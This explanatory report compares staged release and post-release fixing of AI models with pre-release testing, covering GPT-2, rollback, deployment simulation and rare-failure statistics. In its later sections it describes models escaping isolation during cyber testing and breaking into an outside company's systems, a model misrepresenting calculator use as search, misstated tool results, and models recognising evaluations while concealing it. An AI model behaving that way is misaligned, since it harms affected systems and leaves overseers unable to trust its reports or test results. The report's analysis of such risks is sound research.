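# Releasing AI models in stages and fixing them afterwards, compared with testing before release

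## What releasing in stages and fixing afterwards means

AI developers often release a new model to a few people first, watch what happens, and widen access if little goes wrong. If something does go wrong, they change the model or withdraw it. This practice is called iterative deployment. The developer releases successive models or features early and in steps, and uses what it learns from each step to shape the next. Iterative deployment is used alongside pre-release testing, which covers everything a developer does to find a model's faults before people outside the company can use it. Defenders of early release, notably OpenAI, argue that real use reveals problems no test would find. Critics reply that finding problems this way harms users and bystanders.

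How much a developer can put right afterwards depends first of all on what it has handed over.

### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is a program that has learned from examples how to produce text, images or other output. It consists of many simple, connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes. The finished weights are stored in a very large file, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

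Developers build safeguards into both a model's weights and the software around it. They change the weights through further training that rewards acceptable answers and penalises harmful ones. The software can include a filter that blocks dangerous requests or replies. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A patch is a change to a released model or the software around it that is meant to correct a fault. Tightening a filter is far less work than training a model again.

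A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users reach it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other companies' software sends it requests. Because the provider keeps the weights, it can monitor use, change the model quickly, cut off a customer's access or shut the model down. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, keep and alter. The provider cannot recall it, and its safeguards are easier to remove. A user who runs a private copy can leave out the filter, and can retrain the weights until the model stops refusing.

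### The path of a release

A cautious release goes through the steps below, though companies merge or skip some of them. Many hosted models never reach the last step.

| Step | Who has access | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The whole model |
| Outside testers | Specialists whom the developer invites to look for faults | Access, though not what the testers have learned |
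| Limited preview | Chosen users, such as vetted companies or security researchers | Access, account by account, though not the output users already hold |
| Staged rollout | A growing share of ordinary users | The new version, since users can return to the old one |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up | Any version or feature, at the price of disrupting customers who depend on it |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing already downloaded |

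Even the first row, internal use, carries some risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe dangers, says that if a model is highly capable at cyberattacks, safeguards against its misbehaviour must be in place before large-scale internal use. Outside testers may not be fully independent, because those who share unflattering results may fear losing early access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead. Limited previews drew new attention in 2026, when some developers at first offered their strongest models only to vetted organisations.

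In a staged rollout, the small group that gets the new version first is called the canary, after the birds miners carried to warn them of gas. The developer compares this group with users still on the old version and decides whether to continue the rollout, pause it or roll it back. Rolling back means returning users to an earlier version, or switching a model or feature off.

All this assumes that the developer keeps control of each step. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted releases into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and noted that a company can revoke access to a model it hosts but cannot reliably restrict one that people download. Researchers pass files to colleagues, and users share passwords. In 2022 Stability AI tried to release a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion first and the weights later, but the weights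 leaked after 12 days.

Other developers can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can speed the spread of advanced capabilities even from closed models. Switching off the original does not affect models already trained on its answers. Still, the largest drop in control comes at the bottom of the table, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this drop makes what a developer does before release even more important.

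### GPT-2, 2019

The first well-known staged release was of open weights. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It took a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, but its paragraphs were more coherent than those of earlier models. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and listed fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It expected others to reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the implications of such systems. OpenAI called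 the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI had no release timetable in February. In May it decided to publish in stages, which MIT Technology Review described that August as revising its stance. It released the model with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November (Synced, 2019). OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million. Selected partners received the larger versions early, for research.

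OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 at each stage. Each version was public from the first day, and OpenAI could not have recalled it once it was out. GPT-2 is therefore a case of iterative deployment without a staged rollout in the present sense, and with no possibility of rollback. OpenAI could withhold only the versions it had not yet released. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to release the largest.

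Over the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI and outside researchers studied its risks. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles that GPT-2 had written and a human had selected. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A later Cornell survey rated the credibility of the model's text out of ten, and the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and found that it could produce usable propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, well short of the 99.9% or more that the company thought a working detector would probably need. OpenAI had seen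 "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

Only that last finding depended on watching what people did with the released models, and it is the weakest because the copies ran on other people's machines, where OpenAI could not observe them. The surveys, the retraining and the detector were tests that partners who already had the unreleased model could have run without anything being published. OpenAI did learn something about benefits from how people used GPT-2. By August a company had built a tool on it that completes programmers' code, an application missing from OpenAI's February list. On harm, though, GPT-2 is better evidence for taking time over tests than for learning from release.

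Most critics in 2019 thought OpenAI was too cautious. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the affair a publicity stunt. In the same report, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, argued that withholding the model hurt students and researchers with few resources and would hardly stop a malicious group from rebuilding it. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI answered that they were not highly confident the good uses would outnumber the bad.

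Zhang (2019) argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that restricting access makes sense for destructive technologies such as engineered viruses, because knowing about a virus protects nobody. Zhang argued that deceptive technologies lose much of their power once the public knows what they can do, as happened with Photoshop. Zhang would have accepted a short delay before release, with a fixed end date.

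The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to OpenAI's use of the term "responsible disclosure", the custom by which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the vendor has patched it. EFF argued that believable fake text has no vendor and nothing to patch, and that society is what is vulnerable and has to learn about the problem in order to adapt. EFF also complained that a few journalists had tried the full model before academics could, and that OpenAI had published a list of worries instead of a proper risk assessment.

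How much time the delay could gain depended on how soon others copied GPT-2. In a February post carried by Zeus News, the researcher Zachary Lipton expected that any of tens of laboratories could produce equivalent work within a month or two. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, but none had published a full-size version. Two master's students at Brown University published the first that month. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of rented computing and stressed that the two had no earlier experience with language models. The critics were right that copying was easy, but a public copy still took about six months, partly because others chose to hold back. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced a replication and meant to publish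 it in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking with the company.

OpenAI gave outside users access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API. This let OpenAI see how people used the model and cut off their access, which it could not do with GPT-2 in 2019. In a survey of releases up to 2022, Solaiman found that limited access like this became more common for language models after GPT-2.

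### Complement or substitute

A developer's ability to monitor a released model and withdraw it can support two different claims, which people who argue about release often confuse.

One claim is that correcting a model after release complements testing it beforehand. Suppose a company tests a chatbot for help with phishing and finds that its filter holds. After release, monitoring shows that some users get the same help by breaking the request into innocent-looking pieces, and the company patches the filter. The patch fixes a problem the tests missed and doesn't replace any of them. Hardly anyone objects to using correction this way. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* described developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring so that one can fail without disaster. The layers are needed because skilled attackers given ten attempts still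 got past safeguards about half the time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise provides for risk assessment before and after deployment, drawing partly on post-release monitoring.

The other claim is that a company may skip some tests before release because it will watch the model afterwards and can correct problems. For example, until April 2025 OpenAI assessed new models for their power to persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left that risk to be handled through rules for how its models should behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop assessing models for this danger before release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told them this was a mistake when models were growing more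 persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, found it reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical attack.

The same framework limits how far such a swap can go. OpenAI prepares in advance for a capability when the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion means that the harm strikes at once or that no feasible measure can remedy it. A footnote adds that a company can learn about existing risks from past deployments, while new and severe risks may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened. Help with biological weapons is on the list, and nobody proposes releasing a model to find out whether it provides such help.

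The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict risk in the world. This is a good reason to keep monitoring models after release, but it justifies dropping a test only if monitoring would catch the same fault soon enough and while the damage can still be repaired. The rest of this report examines which harms and which kinds of release meet those conditions.

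## The argument that real use reveals what testing cannot

OpenAI has made the fullest case for releasing models early, in a run of posts from 2022 to 2026. It never sets the argument out in numbered steps, but the posts add up to this:

1. Users do things with a model that its testers did not imagine.
2. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, each surprise is small.
3. The developer can fix the faults that show up in use before they do great damage.
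4. Society adapts better to gradual change than to one large jump.
5. So it is safer to release early and in steps than to work in secret for years and then release something very powerful.

The conclusion follows only if all four claims above it hold, and the evidence for them varies a good deal in quality.

### Users do what testers do not imagine

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, with usage rules and monitoring designed around dangers that it and other researchers had predicted. These included misleading political content from GPT-3 and, later, malicious software from Codex, a model that writes program code. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of "actors" misusing GPT-3 for purposes that went far beyond propaganda, such as writing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist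 fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some kinds of misuse, and others were more common than it had expected.

Real use also showed that one safeguard addressed the wrong risk. Past propagandists had written long misleading texts by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts that promote misleading content might be the greater risk. Testers who looked only at the quality of GPT-3's essays would probably have missed this.

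Still, the 2022 findings show only what OpenAI's testers failed to imagine, and other testers might have foreseen more. Anyone who had run an email service, for example, might have thought of spam advertising pills. OpenAI published no breakdown of the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how many were true surprises. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* responds to the demand for more testing by saying that in some cases no amount of prevention can completely remove the potential for unintended harm. That is surely right, but it leaves open how much prevention is enough.

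OpenAI has since found a way to get part of this knowledge before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing that model's reply and having the new model answer instead. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and estimated how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after launch. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were much larger. The method would also have caught "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. That was the only new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied.

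So a developer can learn some of what real use reveals before releasing a new model. But the conversations exist only because OpenAI released its earlier models, and people may ask a more capable model for different things. OpenAI also warns that the method misses very rare failures.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, agrees that safety research needs constant contact with evidence, but in its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that evidence comes mostly from experiments in which researchers train and evaluate models. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began releasing Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

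That history counts against the strongest version of OpenAI's claim. In November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference that confronting reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). This goes further than anything in the 2022 post. Real use is the best source of evidence for some faults, but it is one of several sources.

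### Small steps keep surprises small

What users discover about one model helps with the next only if the two are alike. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes how the company's view of progress changed. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, to arrive in a sudden leap from toy problems to world-changing ability. If progress comes in a leap, developers can learn little from today's models about the one that matters, and can only practise by treating weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing models helps safety.

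Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the history in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, saying that GPT-2's gradual release already followed iterative deployment. If he is right, a developer can believe in gradual progress and still hold a model back for months.

The more serious difficulty is that capability can jump between releases even when progress inside the laboratory is smooth. A company that releases once a year releases a year's progress in a day. A steady rise in general ability can also carry a model past the point where some dangerous task becomes possible. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that large models differ from small ones in kind, with "sudden, unpredictable changes", and that some problems might appear only in systems able to deceive people. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023, predicted that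 even a transition that starts slowly would probably happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". If so, the largest jumps between releases would come when mistakes do the most harm.

AI has also advanced faster than OpenAI forecast. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026. By May 2026, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. By the end of November, AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) counted this among the causes of public alarm. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, such a model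 can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

None of this proves that capability jumped, because a forecaster can also misjudge the slope of a smooth curve. The difference hardly matters to a developer planning a release, since a company that cannot predict the size of the next step cannot promise that it will be small.

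OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and dangers of release could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans. In a 2025 statement, it said more specifically that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed without releasing the model itself. In the same statement, it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. These concessions are sensible, but they depend on OpenAI recognising a dangerous model before release, which is what testing is for.

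### Faults can be fixed in time

In 2022, OpenAI planned to learn what it could "at small scale" and apply the lessons before larger launches. The latest full statement of the argument is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer must combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. The company's main example is an internal model that it paused after limited use by staff revealed failures its tests had missed.

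This works only if somebody notices the fault, the fix is effective, and the damage can be repaired. Spam mostly meets these conditions. It is repetitive and visible, closing the account stops it, and most recipients lose only a few seconds, though someone who swallows the pills may suffer more serious harm. Other misuse is harder to see. A developer can count only what it catches, so we can't tell from the hundreds of actors OpenAI stopped how many it missed. In 2022 OpenAI asked which safety incidents it might still be failing to detect, and admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse where it had no clear policy. It also needed a study to find out that one of its fixes, the cap on output length, did little.

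One of the most serious known failures happened before any release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing models for cybersecurity risks, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. OpenAI recounted in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

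Defenders of early release can fairly argue that a model can do harm while still in the laboratory, so years of secrecy would not be safe either. But the episode weakens the claim that developers fix faults before those faults do damage. OpenAI was running the tests itself, on its own computers, and the correction still came after the break-in.

Altman has called such incidents lessons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, also quoted him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. He would not give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. This position is more defensible than the claim that every fault gets fixed in time. It is also narrower, because it no longer covers disasters, and it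 leaves open whether the people harmed agreed to the trade-off.

OpenAI has begun to ask for evidence of safety before work on its most capable systems continues. In September 2026, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Much depends on who judges the safeguards sufficient, but requiring proof before the next step is still very different from learning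 by release.

### Society adapts better to gradual change

A developer could accept that testing finds most faults and still want to release early, so that people have time to get used to AI. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, adjust the economy and write regulation. It also lets people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low", the essay argued. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, and that this makes planning in advance very hard.

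OpenAI supports this mainly by analogy. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash tests and roads around it. The comparison is apt, but those protections took decades to arrive, and a great many people died on the roads in the meantime. The claim that gradual change is easier to absorb is plausible, but OpenAI's main posts on iterative deployment do not measure whether anyone adapted between one model and the next.

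Three years after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI called the gap between what AI could do and how most people were using it "immense", which suggests that many people had not adapted. People can hardly adapt to abilities they have never seen. The gap also weakens the case for learning from users, because people cannot reveal the dangers of abilities they do not use.

The argument for staged release depends on small steps in capability and on time for society to adapt between them, but a longer gap between releases makes each step larger. If capability grows at a steady rate *r* and the developer releases a model every *T* months, each step has size *r* × *T*. A developer can keep the steps small and the gaps long only if *r* is low. When progress is fast, more frequent releases make each step smaller, but legislators and schools still face the same total change over the year.

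In October 2026 OpenAI described a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives those who protect computer systems an advantage that may not last. It wanted them to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to attack became widely available. Because the time to adapt is limited, giving defenders AI first helps more than giving it to everyone on the same day.

Developers now reply mainly by proposing to lower *r*. Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier development when needed, so that society's defences can keep up. OpenAI has said it will advocate international standards for when development "should slow or stop". Anthropic also wants governments to strengthen society's resilience, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving them the power to block deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,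 Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for slowing down but called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

The delays so far are short. Landymore reported that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its own security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found this hopelessly inadequate, and had earlier compared Anthropic's approach to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Both delays were for work inside the company. If society needs time to write laws or retrain workers, it needs much longer than six weeks, and releasing in steps will not create that time while development continues at full speed.

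### Limited release and release to everyone

Most of the evidence for iterative deployment comes from use by small groups. OpenAI released GPT-3 as a private beta and studied new uses with a few customers at a time. It published its lessons in 2022, soon after dropping the API's waiting list, so much of the unexpected misuse probably came to light while access was still restricted. The example from July 2026 involved no public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes internal deployment as a separate stage, with close monitoring, before external deployment.

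Small groups do so well because the first thousand users of a model will find many of its common faults. The next ten million will mostly meet the same ones, with ten thousand times as many people exposed. A wider release also brings in rarer failures, odder uses, and malicious people who would never pass a vetting process, but each of those is a reason to widen access gradually, after the developer has dealt with what the smaller group found. OpenAI cautioned in 2022 that models differ in how much they benefit from study before release, and that its approach might not suit every AI system.

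Adaptation is the exception, since a society cannot get used to a technology that only a few thousand people have seen. It can learn a lot from published demonstrations and test results, but probably not everything. OpenAI also favours wide access because it does not want a few institutions to hold most of the power that AI brings. Altman told Politico that letting one laboratory hold the technology and share out the gains would be "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Those are serious reasons, but they concern fairness and power, so a developer who relies on them should say so and not present a general launch as a way of finding faults.

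### The developer's interest in launching

A company that sells access to its models earns revenue from a release while it learns from real use, so it probably finds arguments for early release attractive. The commercial pressure was plain in November 2026, when Altman said that OpenAI planned to become a public company at some point and Anthropic was about to start trading on the stock market.

The fact that interested parties make the argument is a reason to check it, but does not refute it. Whether GPT-3's users wrote spam for dubious medicines does not depend on what OpenAI earned from them. Interested parties can also be right about the pressure they are under. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that evaluating more powerful systems would often take longer and cost it immediate profit, and that what serves a user can harm society. A year later it cited a cap on its shareholders' returns as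 a guard against the temptation to deploy something catastrophic. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Altman told the same November conference that the race was bad and that more caution was warranted, according to Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman maintained that safety, not business pressure, must set the pace.

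Statements like these are easy to make, so it is more telling when a company gives something up, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude in 2022 and OpenAI did when it paused a training run in 2026. Outsiders can also ask a developer to say before launch which findings would make it stop, and to let someone else look for them. OpenAI said in 2023 that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In November 2026 it announced that it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI models for dangerous behaviour.

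## What testing before release can detect

A test can miss a fault because the fault is rare. The larger the test, the rarer a fault has to be to have the same chance of being missed.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of messages and a developer tries *n* of them. Each message goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the messages are independent, all *n* go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is

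1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in ten million messages, the formula gives a test of one million messages about a 9.5% chance of detecting it, so the test will probably miss it. If the released model then handles a billion messages a day, the failure will occur about 100 times a day.

More often, a developer has run a test with no failures and wants to know how high the true failure rate could still be. The convention is to find the rate *p* at which *n* trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

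| Messages tested | Chance of seeing a one-in-ten-million failure | Upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test | Failures a day at that limit, with a billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 63% | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 30 million | 95% | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The same rule limits what a clinical trial with a few thousand patients can reveal. It also applies to the first stage of a rollout, but each failure there reaches a real user.

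The formula makes the test look more sensitive than it is, because it assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the test needs about twice as many messages for the same chance of detecting one. The formula also assumes that the test messages are a fair sample of what users will send, and that the model answers them as it would answer users. Exam-style questions are unlikely to meet either condition.

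### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations, called Deployment Simulation, gets a fair sample by taking it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure:

1. The developer picks conversations with an earlier model at random and cuts each one off just after a message from the user.
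2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model grades every reply for each kind on the list, using fixed instructions. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

The main trial was on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The team replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then checked the forecasts against about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The rest of the 1.3 million conversations came from three earlier releases, which the team studied in hindsight.

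Some forecasts were very accurate. GPT-5.2 had misstated or invented what its tools returned in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7. OpenAI warned that rare errors could be roughly ten times larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which the team predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but later found in 35.2. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

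The simulation was no more accurate on average than that crude assumption, though it came closer to the true rate in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

The simulation seems to predict better than one of OpenAI's existing tests, which gives a new model difficult prompts that earlier models handled badly. In the 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

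Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before launch, improved the simulation after launch, and registered a second set in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Only the second set beat the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin, so the method has yet to show a clear advantage with forecasts made entirely before release.

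Most of the large errors came from the replay software, which did not quite match the system that serves real users. With a perfect match, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the models in the study were closely related, and the paper warns against expecting the same accuracy when a new model can do something quite different.

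OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Noticing a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than counting a known kind, because one strange reply among hundreds of thousands can be mistaken for a glitch. When the team audited GPT-5.4's real conversations, it assumed that it would reliably spot a new kind only after ten occurrences. With 700,000 conversations, and assuming there were at most ten new kinds, it could be 95% sure of finding them all only if each occurred at least once in about 35,000 conversations. If one occurrence were enough, the rule of three would put the limit near one in 230,000. The audit found nothing new, but at a billion messages a day, a fault just below the one-in-35,000 threshold would occur more than 28,000 times daily. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so the method's success with it is little evidence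 of how well it would work for rarer faults.

A company launching its first model has no earlier conversations to replay. OpenAI tried a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Estimates from replaying 100,000 of these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. The replay identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors could therefore run a rougher version of the test without OpenAI's private logs, though they would still need conversations from a chatbot that had already been released.

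Developers can also collect some realistic data before public release from their own staff's use of models, though programmers at an AI company are not typical users. OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions with an unreleased model, which could edit files and send requests over a network. Letting it do this on live systems might have caused the damage the test was meant to predict, so a second model simulated the response to each command. When the second model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and a record of past responses, another model could tell real from simulated sessions only about half the time.

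### Forecasting failures from near misses

Testing may reveal the risk of a failure that is too rare to appear in the test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the share of dangerous answers a request's elicitation probability. Asking each question once shows only whether the model passed or failed that time. Testers can learn how likely it was to fail by sampling many answers, or by reading the probability the model assigns to a particular answer.

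The forecast uses the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They then rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods. It suggests that the highest scores often lie close to a straight line:

ln(1/*n*) = *a* × *Q*(*n*) + *b*

Here *Q*(*n*) is the score that only one request in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the ten results. Extending the line from a test of 1,000 requests gives an estimate of the worst score among 100,000 requests.

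The researchers can also estimate the chance that at least one of many requests produces a dangerous answer. If the requests have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). With enough requests, it can approach 1 even when each request is unlikely to produce a dangerous answer.

To test the method, the team generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but too rough for much finer decisions. The method underestimated the risk from the worst request about a third of the time, while a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than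 overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method also worked when models answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

These results depend on the test requests and later requests coming from the same source. The experiments did not include attackers who change their approach when one fails, as real attackers do. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only over roughly a thousandfold increase in scale. They expect that the line could be extended to billions of requests, but going from a thousand test requests to a billion is a millionfold increase, and a line fitted to ten points could easily curve over that range. If a failure has a cause that never arises in the test, the test will produce no near misses to extrapolate from.

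### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations treat a test as a sample of real use. If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, a larger test only gives a more precise measurement of how it behaves in tests.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations lack most of these clues, and GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of them as tests.

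In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it answers, that the evaluators were reading those notes.

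Models sometimes suspect they are being tested without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching a model's notes for signs of suspicion can therefore miss most of it.

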